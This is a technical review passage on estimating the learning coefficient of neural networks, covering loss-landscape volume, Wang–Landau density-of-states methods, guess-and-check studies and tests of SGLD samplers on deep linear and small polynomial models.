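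The local entropy fell most steeply over an inner range of distances from the trained network and more slowly beyond that range. With more complex data, the steep drop was deeper and generally closer to the network. Farther out, the slopes were nearly the same for the different point datasets. When many labels were flipped, the local entropy rose again over an intermediate range of distances. The digit pairs showed the same overall trend more weakly, with several intermediate pairs out of order.

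The curvature at the trained network cannot explain this pattern. For a quadratic loss, −φ′(r)/r can only stay constant or fall as r grows, because the weighting shifts towards flatter directions. In the experiments it rose at first. Training stopped once the networks classified every example correctly, so they were not exactly at a minimum. Bae and Jeong averaged the loss over opposite directions to cancel any remaining slope, and it still rose faster than quadratically. A volume calculated from second derivatives would therefore be unreliable at these distances.

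### Why a radial profile does not give the exponent

The exponent describes how volume changes with the loss tolerance, but Bae and Jeong varied the distance at a fixed β. The average weight at a given distance does not determine how the losses are distributed there. Suppose that average is e^(−50). A share e^(−50) of the directions could have zero loss while the rest have a very high one, or every direction could have a loss of 0.5. Doubling β would leave the average unchanged in the first case and reduce it to e^(−100) in the second.

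This can matter because the loss of Bae and Jeong's networks is not exactly quadratic, as their results show. If it were, the average would depend only on βr², and changing the distance would be equivalent to changing the temperature.

A β of 100 is also too small for most plausible exponents. If λ were 100, the power law would imply a mean excess loss of λ/β = 1, which is worse than the 0.69 that a two-class network gets by giving both classes equal probability. At β = 10,000, the mean excess loss would be 0.01.

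### Runs that would measure the exponent

The missing runs would repeat the measurement at larger values of β. For a ball of radius R around the trained network, in the same units as r, the total weight is

Z(β) = constant × ∫ r^(d−1) ⟨e^(−βL)⟩ dr,

with the integral running from 0 to R. When m = 1 and L is the excess loss, Z falls as β^(−λ), so the slope of −log Z against log β approaches λ. Sequential Monte Carlo already passes through every smaller β on its way to 100, and it holds the penalty on weights fixed while doing so, as one should with a prior. One could therefore continue the same runs to β = 10³, 10⁴ and beyond, record the averages at the same values of β for every distance, and look for a range where the slope stops changing.

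The loss also needs a minimum at the trained network. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* shows that if the loss is linear with gradient g, and a Gaussian of width σ keeps the samples nearby, β times the mean excess loss is −β²σ²|g|². This becomes more negative as β grows instead of converging to an exponent. A behavioural loss would avoid the problem.

Accuracy matters most near the edge of the ball, because nearly all the weight lies close to R. Doubling the distance multiplies the volume of a 2,545-dimensional ball by about e^1764, and at β = 100 the loss could offset this only if it averaged more than 17 on the outer sphere. Dividing by d makes errors look small, but an error of 0.01 in φ is an error of 25 in log Z, while a tenfold increase in β changes log Z by only 230 if λ = 100.

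To estimate only the exponent, one could sample the whole ball at each β without separating the distances. *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (2019) describes the corresponding integral, in which the mean log-likelihood at each temperature replaces the squared distance in the spring formula. The slope of −log Z is then β times the mean excess loss, which Langevin chains also estimate. Sampling the whole ball would therefore mainly test whether the Langevin chains had sampled the region properly. Keeping the distances separate would also show where the volume lies and whether the samples had reached another minimum.

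## Counting weight settings at every loss level

Density-of-states methods estimate how many weight settings there are at each level of the loss, usually over the whole parameter space. They need no trained network, whereas Bae and Jeong started from one and varied the distance from it.

The simplest case is a network whose weights are each +1 or −1, so the number of settings is finite, though still far too large to list them all. *Density of states in neural networks* (Mele, Menichetti and colleagues, 2024) calculates that visiting all 2¹⁰⁰ settings of 100 weights, at one per nanosecond, would take more than 10¹³ years.

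### The Wang–Landau algorithm

In 2001, the physicists Fugao Wang and David Landau published a random walk that visits all levels about equally often, including very rare ones. Let g(E) be the number of settings at level E, where E might be the number of training errors, and let S(E) = log g(E), which physicists call the entropy. The walk builds up an estimate of S as it goes:

1. Set the estimate of S to zero at every level, start an empty histogram of visits, and set the update size F to 1.
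2. Flip a few weights at random and compute the new level E′.
3. Accept the change with probability min(1, e^(S(E) − S(E′))). Otherwise keep the old weights.
4. Add F to the estimate at the current level and 1 to its histogram count, even if the weights did not change.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the histogram is roughly flat. A common test is that the least-visited level has at least 80% of the average number of visits.
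6. Halve F, empty the histogram and go back to step 2. Stop when F is very small.

Each visit raises the estimate for that level, which makes the walk less likely to return and pushes it towards levels it has not yet reached. If S were exact, the walk would visit each setting in proportion to 1/g(E), and since level E has g(E) settings, it would visit every level equally often. If the estimate at one level is too low, the walk goes there too often and step 4 corrects the error by raising the estimate. A large F corrects big errors quickly but keeps disturbing the estimates, so F has to shrink. Pakman and colleagues stopped at F = 2⁻¹⁷, after 17 halvings.

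The sublevel volume follows by summation:

V(ε) = [sum of e^(S(E)) over levels E ≤ ε] / [sum of e^(S(E)) over all levels].

The algorithm finds S only up to an additive constant, which cancels in this ratio. If the walk covers every level, one can also calculate the constant, because the counts for N binary weights add up to 2^N.

A flat histogram shows that the walk has reached every level, but not that it has explored each level thoroughly. If a level consists of several separate regions and the walk finds only one of them, the estimate of g can be too low.

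Mele and colleagues applied the algorithm to perceptrons and to networks with one hidden layer, using the number of training errors as the level. In a perceptron with two classes, reversing the sign of every weight flips every answer, so g is symmetric about an error rate of one half. With random inputs labelled by another perceptron, g was a bell curve around that point. With images of the digits 0 and 1, it fell almost linearly on either side. With artificial data in two clouds, the single peak split into two as the clouds moved apart, with one peak at the lowest error rate and the other at the highest. Most random settings then classified the data almost perfectly or almost perfectly backwards. Mislabelling some of the points moved the peaks back towards the middle. The volume of good solutions therefore depends heavily on the data, even for a fixed network.

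### The volume hypothesis and guess-and-check

Recording test accuracy during the walk can also show how well typical low-loss networks generalise. This tests the volume hypothesis, which is the idea that among weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well occupy much more volume than those that don't.

This claim is about total volume, whereas the local volumes of normal and poisoned networks described earlier are for individual basins. Fan and colleagues point out that a type of solution can dominate the total even if each of its minima has a small volume, provided there are enough of them.

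The most direct test is guess-and-check, which draws weights from the prior until a setting fits the training data. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tried this with 2 to 32 images from two classes, drawing each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. The guessed networks did about as well on test images as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

However, they compared only networks with similar training loss, after rescaling the weights to make the losses comparable. In slides for a talk, *Loss landscape is all you need*, they say that SGD would do much better without this restriction, because most guessed networks have a higher loss. They also tested other gradient-free searches on larger datasets, with similar results, but acknowledge that those searches do not directly support the volume hypothesis.

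*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) repeated the comparison and reached the opposite conclusion. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, guessed networks classified 82.8% of test images correctly, and SGD starting from weights between −1 and 1 reached 83.6%. But such large initial weights make the loss tiny as soon as the network fits the data, so the gradients almost vanish and training effectively stops. With standard initial weights, SGD reached 96.3%. Starting SGD from guessed networks that already fitted the data raised their average test accuracy from 82.5% to 95%. The better solutions must therefore occupy only a small part of the volume that fits the data.

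Guessing still did much better than the 50% expected by chance, so volume explains some of the generalisation. Peleg and Hein also repeated some experiments with 128 images of the digits 0 and 7. Randomly chosen labels would all be correct with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, so guess-and-check could succeed only because random networks are strongly biased towards functions that suit this task.

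Widening the networks improved SGD but had little effect on the guessed networks or on the probability that a random network fits the data. Adding layers lowered that probability and made the guessed networks worse. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied width and depth in a simpler problem, reconstructing a matrix from partial measurements by writing it as a product of other matrices. They proved that as the width grows, guess-and-check eventually does no better than a random draw that ignores the data. This makes sense because the entries of a product of very wide random matrices are nearly independent, so fitting some of them gives no information about the rest. For linear networks with suitably normalised weights, however, they proved that guess-and-check approaches perfect generalisation as the depth grows. Gradient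 descent is already known to generalise well on this problem, so the volume hypothesis fails for wide networks in at least one case.

### Evidence from networks with continuous weights

Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, used the Wang–Landau algorithm with continuous weights. The task was to separate two intertwined spirals, given 40 training points. The networks had three or four hidden layers of six or eight neurons, for a total of 116 to 258 parameters. Zhang confined each parameter to a fixed interval and defined a region's entropy as the logarithm of its share of the resulting box's volume.

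Test accuracy, averaged over the volume at a given training loss, was 83% to 87%. Networks trained to the same loss with the Adam optimiser averaged 71% to 78%. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 2,000 narrowed the gap by one to three percentage points, so better training might have narrowed it further. Among networks that fitted the data perfectly, typical test accuracy rose with depth and fell with width, the same directions as in the theorems of Alexander and colleagues.

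In *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used molecular dynamics to extend this to larger networks. The weights move like particles, and the gradient of the current entropy estimate pushes them away from combinations of training loss and test accuracy already visited. One gradient calculation moves all the weights at once. Accuracy changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so the method uses a smooth approximation instead.

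On four tasks, typical networks at a given low training loss generally did as well as trained ones or better, even though Yang and colleagues tuned the learning rate and batch size for training. They call this the high-entropy advantage. It was larger in narrow networks, and it disappeared in one regression task when each hidden layer had 1,000 neurons.

The same group found a larger advantage in networks that fit their training data long before they generalise, a pattern known as grokking. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* presents an optimiser, based on the Wang–Landau method, that removes this delay. In *The Grokked Illusion* (2026), networks sampled from high-entropy regions kept about 95% test accuracy on modular arithmetic after memorising new, noisy data, while conventionally trained networks dropped to about 75%.

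### Does the amount of data explain the conflict?

Pakman and colleagues suspected that random sampling does worse in Peleg and Hein's experiments than in those of Yang and colleagues because Peleg and Hein used very little data. To test this, they estimated how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy in three networks with 75,958 to 151,862 binary weights. They used 30, 300 or 600 training images in ten classes. The most common test accuracy among settings with no training errors is the one that guess-and-check would almost always produce.

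For their base model on handwritten digits (MNIST), the results were:

| Training images | Random sampling | Full-batch gradient training | Gap in points | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |

The gap also shrank as the number of images rose from 30 to 600 for the other two networks, and for all three networks on a dataset of clothing images. The trend was less consistent between 300 and 600 images. When the networks were trained with small batches instead of the full dataset, the gap grew slightly in three of the six cases.

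The conclusion also depends on the measure. The last column of the table, which we calculated from the accuracies, gives the ratio of random sampling's test errors to gradient training's. With 30 images the ratio was 1.7, and with 600 it was 2.2. It rose for all three networks on MNIST and fell for all three on the clothing images. Part of the shrinking gap in accuracy on MNIST may therefore reflect that both methods were approaching 100%.

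The amount of data cannot be the whole explanation either. Zhang used only 40 examples, barely more than Peleg and Hein, and random sampling still did better. It also did better with 250 images in the MNIST experiment by Yang and colleagues, yet did worse by 16.6 points with 300 in the binary network. Network size may also matter. Zhang's networks had three to six parameters per training example and the MNIST network had about 1.4, while the binary networks had at least 126 weights per example. This would fit the finding that the high-entropy advantage fades in wide networks, although the studies also differ in their tasks, training methods and types of weight.

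### Why these counts do not give the exponent

A commenter on beren's online essay *thoughts on loss landscapes and why deep learning works* describes much of singular learning theory as an asymptotic analysis of the density of states. That analysis studies the limit as ε goes to zero, but binary weights have only finitely many settings. Below some positive ε, only the best settings remain, so V(ε) is constant and the exponent is zero.

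Measuring accuracy instead of loss causes the same problem even when the weights are continuous, because the settings with no training errors together have positive volume. With 600 training examples, V(ε) equals that volume for every ε below 1/600, so λ is zero and the prefactor c contains all the information.

That prefactor is still a useful measure of complexity. If a random draw has probability p of giving the target function, guess-and-check needs at most about 1/p tries on average. Pakman and colleagues explain that standard learning theory then implies that the number of examples needed to generalise grows roughly as log(1/p).

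Their own runs can't provide this number because they covered only networks with zero to five training errors and test accuracies within a ten-point range. The counts therefore don't add up to 2^N, and the constant in S remains unknown. A slope between one error and five wouldn't depend on the constant, but excluding the other test accuracies might still affect it. Even these restricted runs took 274 to 645 hours at the two larger data sizes, with four or six walks in parallel on separate graphics processors.

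### What a continuous version would need

With continuous weights and a suitable loss, the density of states determines the exponent λ. Where V = cε^λ, a plot of log volume per bin against log ε has slope λ − 1 for bins of equal width in ε, and λ for bins of equal width in log ε. Yang and colleagues recorded entropy against the logarithm of the training loss, so one could sum the volume over all test accuracies at each loss and read λ(ε) from the slope, provided the minimum loss is close enough to zero. They reported the test accuracies but not this slope.

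One of their checks, an ordinary molecular dynamics run on the MNIST network at β = 200, gives a rough idea of the learning coefficient. The training loss settled at about 0.04. The mean excess loss cannot be larger than this, so β times the mean is at most about 8, compared with 181 for a quadratic bowl with 362 parameters. The loss was still falling slowly, so this is only a rough Langevin estimate at one temperature.

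The box around the weights can also distort the exponent. Cross-entropy loss usually keeps falling as the output weights grow, so the minimum is where some weights have reached their limits. Near that point, the loss is typically linear in those weights. For the loss w₁ + w₂, with both weights between 0 and 1, the volume is ε²/2 and the exponent is 2, compared with 1 for a quadratic bowl. A squared or behavioural loss with its minimum inside the region would avoid this distortion.

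The steps also have to become smaller as the loss falls, since the region narrows. Pakman and colleagues divided the range of accuracies into overlapping windows, ran a separate walk in each, and let neighbouring walks exchange settings. They then shifted the resulting curves to match where the windows overlapped. With windows in log ε, each walk could use its own step size. The walks would need only the training loss, so with 600 training images, leaving out the 10,000 test images would reduce the computation per step by a factor of about 18.

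The main difficulty is the number of steps. In a quadratic bowl, V changes by a factor of e when log ε changes by 1/λ, and a typical accepted step moves about that far. Because the walk goes up and down at random, crossing a tenfold range of ε takes roughly (2.3λ)² steps. For λ = 250 this is about 330,000, similar to the 580,000 loss evaluations estimated earlier for a whole nested-sampling run over the same range. But the Wang–Landau walk has to cross the range many times before its estimates settle. Each walk in the binary networks made about 1.5 million steps per hour. At that speed, one crossing would take 13 minutes for λ = 250, nearly four days for λ = 5,000 and 25 years for λ = 250,000. Dividing the range into ten windows would reduce the number of steps in each window by a factor of about 100, but long, thin regions would increase the number.

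## Tests on models whose exponent is known

Nobody knows the true λ of an ordinary neural network, so we can't check a slope measured on one. A test needs a degenerate model simple enough that we can derive its exponent exactly with algebra. Researchers have tested Langevin estimates on deep linear networks, which can have a hundred million parameters, and on small models with two. Nobody appears to have published such a test of nested sampling or any other volume method, although a model with eight parameters would be enough to start with.

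### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies its input by N matrices W₁, …, W_N in turn, with no nonlinear function between them. It can only compute functions that a single matrix could, but many choices of the N matrices have the same product, so its minima are degenerate. For example, multiplying one layer by an invertible matrix and the next by its inverse leaves the product unchanged. If the target is a matrix T and the inputs are suitably scaled, the excess loss is ‖W_N⋯W₁ − T‖², the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the product and those of T.

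Aoyagi and Watanabe solved the case of two matrices in 2005, for every size and rank, as *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024) recounts. *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (2013) uses their multiplicities as well as their exponents. In 2024 Miki Aoyagi extended the result to any number of layers. The general formula depends on the rank r of T, the input and output widths, and the widths of the narrowest layers, which a set of inequalities picks out. If every layer has width q, it reduces to

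λ = r(2q − r)/2 + [(N+1)(q−r)² + b(N−b)] / (4N),

where b is the remainder when q − r is divided by N. A q × q matrix of rank r has r(2q − r) free parameters, and the first term is half that number. The second term comes from the part of the product that has to stay at zero. For a single layer, the formula gives the ordinary value q²/2. For ten layers of width 1,000 and a target of rank 250, it gives λ = 373,437.5, compared with d/2 = 5 million.

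Aoyagi's formula gives only the global coefficient. Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024) showed how to find the local coefficient at any optimal parameter from the ranks of the products of neighbouring layers. Hitchcock and Hoogland turned this into an algorithm, but it becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 parameters.

Deep linear networks also vary less than they appear to, because their λ is always half the number of independent constraints that define the largest piece of the optimal set through the point. In general, this value is only an upper bound on λ, and a loss such as w⁴ has a lower λ. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore warn against extrapolating from deep linear networks to other networks.

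Earlier estimators were tested only on small models. *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (2019) used two-matrix models because their exact λ values were available. *Learning under Singularity* (2024) reports an estimate of 6.329 for a two-matrix model with 21 parameters, where the exact value is 6. This case was easy because the target had full rank and λ was half the number of entries in the product.

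### How accurate are the Langevin estimates?

Furman and Lau compared SGLD estimates with Aoyagi's formula on 545 random networks with about 1,000 to 100 million parameters. They had to reduce the step size from 5×10⁻⁷ for the smallest networks to 2×10⁻⁸ for the largest. Each chain ran for 10,000 or 50,000 steps, of which they used only the last tenth. They concluded that the estimates were accurate at every size, although they show the errors only in plots. Some chains became unstable and produced no estimate.

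Furman and Lau acknowledge a flaw in the comparison. They estimated the local coefficient at a random optimal parameter but compared it with the global coefficient, which is only a lower bound on the local one.

They also compared SGLD with a sampler that computes gradients on the full dataset and corrects for step-size errors. On a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, the two agreed almost exactly for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples, so random batches added little error. But both samplers started from the same point and used the same step size, so they could have shared any error from slow exploration.

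Hitchcock and Hoogland fixed the flaw by constructing optimal parameters whose local coefficient they could calculate. They compared SGLD with four variants:

- RMSPropSGLD scales each parameter's step by a running average of its squared gradients.
- AdamSGLD also uses a running average of the gradients themselves.
- SGHMC gives the parameters momentum and friction.
- SGNHT adjusts the friction automatically to hold the temperature steady.

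Each setting had 100 test problems, with a million training examples and 50,000 steps per chain. The "special" parameters are the most degenerate ones, where Aoyagi's formula applies. The "generic" parameters are usually less degenerate, and the algorithm that computes their exact learning coefficients limited those networks to about 10,000 parameters.

| Sampler | Generic, about 10,000 parameters | Special, about 10,000 parameters | Special, 1 million to 100 million parameters |
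|---|---|---|---|
| SGLD | Accurate | Too low, with a wide spread | Unbiased only at step sizes where many runs fail |
| RMSPropSGLD, AdamSGLD | Too high, with a small spread | Slightly too high at most | Best overall |
| SGHMC, SGNHT | Accurate | Accurate, with a wider spread | Less reliable than the adaptive samplers |

Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend RMSPropSGLD for large models. It was accurate over a wider range of step sizes than SGLD and more reliably ranked networks in the right order. When its step size is too large, the failure is obvious because the estimates are far above d/2 or it returns no number, whereas SGLD can return a plausible wrong answer. The advantage of the adaptive samplers was narrower at 100 million parameters than at 10 million, and less clear at 100,000.

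These results show what a well-tuned sampler can do. Every sampler had an average error near zero at some step size, but one can identify that step size from the errors only if one already knows λ. For other networks, Furman and Lau suggest calculating how often the self-correcting sampler would accept SGLD's steps, and aiming for 90% to 95%. A lower rate means that the steps are too large. (Their written advice accidentally reverses this and recommends increasing the step size.)

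### Why theory does not guarantee convergence

The loss of an N-layer linear network is a polynomial of degree 2N, so with two or more layers its gradient grows faster than linearly. Hitchcock and Hoogland cite a theorem that Langevin chains with a fixed step size diverge under this condition. The loss w⁴ shows why. With step size η and inverse temperature β, each step changes w to

w(1 − 2ηβw²) + noise.

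If ηβw² is greater than 1, the step overshoots zero and lands farther away on the other side. The next overshoot is larger, and the chain diverges.

A chain that starts near the minimum may take a very long time to reach the region where it can diverge. That region begins where βw⁴ = 1/(η²β), and a chain near equilibrium reaches it with a probability of very roughly e^(−1/(η²β)) per step. At β = 72,000, the usual value for a million examples, this probability is about one in a million for a step size of 10⁻³. For a step size of 10⁻⁴ it is e^(−1400), so no practical run would diverge. The theorem is about infinitely long runs, whereas the experiments need only a good sample from near one minimum, and nobody has yet proved that the chains provide one.

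*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) adds that a fixed step size probably leaves a bias even with unlimited samples, and that nobody has calculated how large this bias is. Convergence theorems exist for step sizes that shrink over time, but the standard theorem also assumes the limit on gradient growth that deep linear networks violate.

### Exact values for two-parameter models

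In August 2026, *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* presented an algorithm that finds the local λ at the origin for any polynomial loss in two parameters with rational coefficients. The algorithm first plots each term x^i y^j of the loss as the point (i, j). The Newton polygon is the convex hull of these points and everything above and to the right of them. In suitable coordinates, λ = 1/δ, where (δ, δ) is the point at which the diagonal i = j enters the polygon.

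For w₁² + w₂⁴, the points are (2, 0) and (0, 4). The diagonal crosses the line between them at δ = 4/3, which gives λ = 3/4, as before. For (w₁ + w₂)², the polygon gives δ = 1 and so λ = 1, but the true value is 1/2. Replacing w₂ by w₂ − w₁ turns the loss into w₂², and the polygon then gives the correct λ. The algorithm searches for such substitutions. Older methods could repeat them forever, and the paper's main advance is a proven limit on how many are needed.

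The paper tested SGLD on small networks that apply the same 2 × 2 weight matrix in every layer, with two parameters in total. When the activation function is squaring, the results are:

| Layers | Exact λ | SGLD estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 = 0.750 | 0.677 | −9.7% |
| 2 | 1/4 = 0.250 | 0.154 | −38.4% |
| 3 | 3/28 ≈ 0.107 | 0.038 | −64.5% |
| 4 | 1/20 = 0.050 | 0.014 | −72.0% |
| 5 | 3/124 ≈ 0.024 | 0.006 | −75.2% |

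SGLD also gave estimates that were too low for cubes and fourth powers, and it became numerically unstable on the deepest networks. On one layer, the exact calculation took 0.05 seconds and SGLD took nearly eight minutes, but they ran on different computers.

The large errors probably come more from the settings than from the method. All the runs used 10,000 steps of size 10⁻⁵, so the random noise moves each parameter by only about √(10,000 × 10⁻⁵) = 0.32. For the five-layer network, the loss grows roughly as the 62nd power of the distance from the origin in most directions. At β = 10,000, low-loss parameters therefore extend to a distance of around 0.9. The chains were too short to reach that distance, so they mostly sampled places where the loss was almost zero. The paper notes that it used one fixed set of settings and that SGLD is sensitive to them.

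These models would be good tests of a volume method because they have the higher-order flatness that deep linear networks lack, and one can compute their volumes by ordinary numerical integration. *Symmetries and Singularities* (2026) gives exact local coefficients for further models and proposes testing SGLD and two other samplers on them, but does not propose a volume method.

### A test with eight parameters

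Two 2 × 2 matrices A and B with target zero are enough to separate the methods. The loss is L = ‖AB‖², and we measure the volume around A = B = 0. There are eight parameters, so d/2 = 4. The equal-width formula, with N = 2, q = 2 and r = 0, gives

λ = (3 × 4)/8 = 3/2.

We can confirm this by counting constraints. The product AB is zero if A = 0 or B = 0, each of which takes four equations. It is also zero if A has rank one and both columns of B are multiples of a vector that A sends to zero. Three numbers describe such an A and two more describe B, so this part of the optimal set has five dimensions. With eight parameters in total, that leaves only three constraints, and the exponent is half that number, 3/2.

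To find the volume itself, give each of the eight parameters a standard Gaussian prior. For any A, we can rotate the coordinates so that A stretches one direction by s₁ and the perpendicular direction by a smaller factor s₂. If b₁ and b₂ are the rows of B in these coordinates, then

L = s₁²|b₁|² + s₂²|b₂|².

Most near-optimal parameters have s₂ of order √ε, which has a probability proportional to √ε. They also have |b₁|² of order ε, which has a probability proportional to ε because b₁ has two components. The product is proportional to ε^(3/2), and working out the constant gives V ≈ (π/6)ε^(3/2). There is no logarithm, so m = 1. (Hitchcock and Hoogland state that the multiplicity is greater than 1 at their special parameters, but this is an exception.)

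The next term in the volume is of order ε² log(1/ε). Including it gives the following predictions for an ideal nested-sampling run:

| ε | V(ε) | λ(ε) |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 4.3×10⁻⁴ | 1.42 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 5.1×10⁻⁷ | 1.49 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 5.2×10⁻¹⁰ | 1.50 |

With 500 live points, such a run would need about 10,700 steps to reach ε = 10⁻⁶. The slope over the last 3,400 steps, from ε = 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶, should be 1.49 ± 0.03. Directly counting draws from the prior can check the start of the run, because about 4,300 of ten million draws should have a loss below 10⁻².

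A few thousand random directions should give a slope close to 2 instead of 3/2. At distance ρ from the origin, the entries of A and B are both proportional to ρ, so the loss is proportional to ρ⁴. The distance to the cutoff is therefore proportional to ε^(1/4), and its eighth power to ε², which gives a slope of 2. At ε = 10⁻⁴, the distance to the cutoff is typically about 0.18, but half of the near-optimal volume is more than 1.2 from the origin. Only about one direction in 100,000 reaches that far, and at ε = 10⁻⁶ only one in 100 million, so a sample of a few thousand would probably include none of them.

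The same loss has other minima that test for different errors, as long as we measure the volume in a small ball around each:

| Minimum | Exact λ | Half the Hessian's rank | Predicted slope from typical lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0, B = 0 | 3/2 | 0 | 2 |
| A = 0, B = identity | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| A = diag(1, 0), B = diag(0, 1) | 3/2 | 3/2 | 4 |

The last two rows give d/2 because the loss is quadratic along typical lines. A method that only counted curved directions would pass these two tests but fail the one at the origin.

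Larger matrices make the test harder without making the exact value harder to calculate. When both matrices are q × q, with q even, and the target is zero, the exact value at the origin is 3q²/8 and typical lines give q²/2. For q = 30, the model has 1,800 parameters, and the predictions are 337.5 for an ideal nested-sampling run and 450 for lines. One live point would need about 1.4 million loss evaluations to reduce ε tenfold, by the earlier estimate of 2.3λd evaluations. Each evaluation multiplies two 30 × 30 matrices once, which takes microseconds. Even with a hundred times as many evaluations to allow for the descent and slow mixing, the run should take less than an hour or so, so computing time does not explain the lack of a published test.

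### Does the case against direct methods hold?

Hoogland and van Wingerden (2023) make the usual objection in *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, an online introduction to the learning coefficient. They call computing the volume of a basin "intractable" because volume scales exponentially with dimension and because the true population loss is unknown. In a fuller version of the argument, the volumes are too small for their ratios to be usable, and measuring them would require uniform draws below a loss ceiling, which are infeasible in high dimension, whereas SGLD avoids all these problems.

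In the earlier bowl with 1,000 parameters, the near-optimal share of the prior was 10⁻²⁰³⁶. Buchner lists posterior regions that occupy e^(−10,000) of the prior as a known difficulty for samplers. But a tiny volume is a problem only for methods that rely on a random draw landing in it, while nested sampling can reach it by taking more steps.

The ratios can still be usable when the volumes are small. If λ = 50, reducing ε tenfold lowers log V by 115. An error of 1 in that difference, which is nearly a factor of three in volume, changes the estimated exponent by less than 1%. For a given error in log V, the relative error in the exponent is smaller when the exponent is larger. Hoogland and van Wingerden argue that the way volume scales with ε matters more than the volume itself, and a ratio measures that scaling. Ratios from random directions give the wrong exponent because typical lines miss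 most of the region, not because the volumes are small.

The unknown population loss affects both approaches, since SGLD also samples using the training loss. Watanabe's theorem about the average loss at β = n/log n protects the SGLD estimate against noise in the data. A nested-sampling run can use the same theorem, because one run provides posterior samples at any temperature, as Skilling points out. We would multiply the volume between successive recorded losses by e^(−βε), use the results as weights to average the loss, and apply the usual Langevin formula. We would keep the protection against noise but no longer read the slope directly at very small ε. In the eight-parameter test at β = 72,000, exact sampling by either method should give 1.49.

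Constrained draws are the serious obstacle. For a few thousand parameters, the main difficulty is computing time, although nobody can guarantee that the chains explore a curved region properly. For millions of parameters, existing methods require too much computation. A Langevin chain of 50,000 steps with batches of 500 examples processes 25 million examples, or 25 passes through a dataset of a million, whereas a single constrained draw for a network with a million parameters would need about a million passes. Faster samplers or computers could make such draws feasible.

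SGLD avoids the descent from the prior and the hard ceiling, but it still has to explore the low-loss region. In Furman and Lau's largest networks, the noise in a whole run moves each parameter by only about 0.03, while the penalty that keeps the chain near its starting point allows movements of about 1. Such small movements do no harm if the valley has the same cross-section along its whole length, because the average loss is then the same everywhere in it. If the valley becomes wider or flatter farther out, the chain will miss that part and the estimate can be wrong. This may be why SGLD underestimates the learning coefficient at the most degenerate parameters of small linear networks, although Hitchcock and Hoogland found that larger steps did not help much and made more runs fail. SGLD therefore needs far less computation than descending from the prior, but its estimates are no more guaranteed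 to be right.
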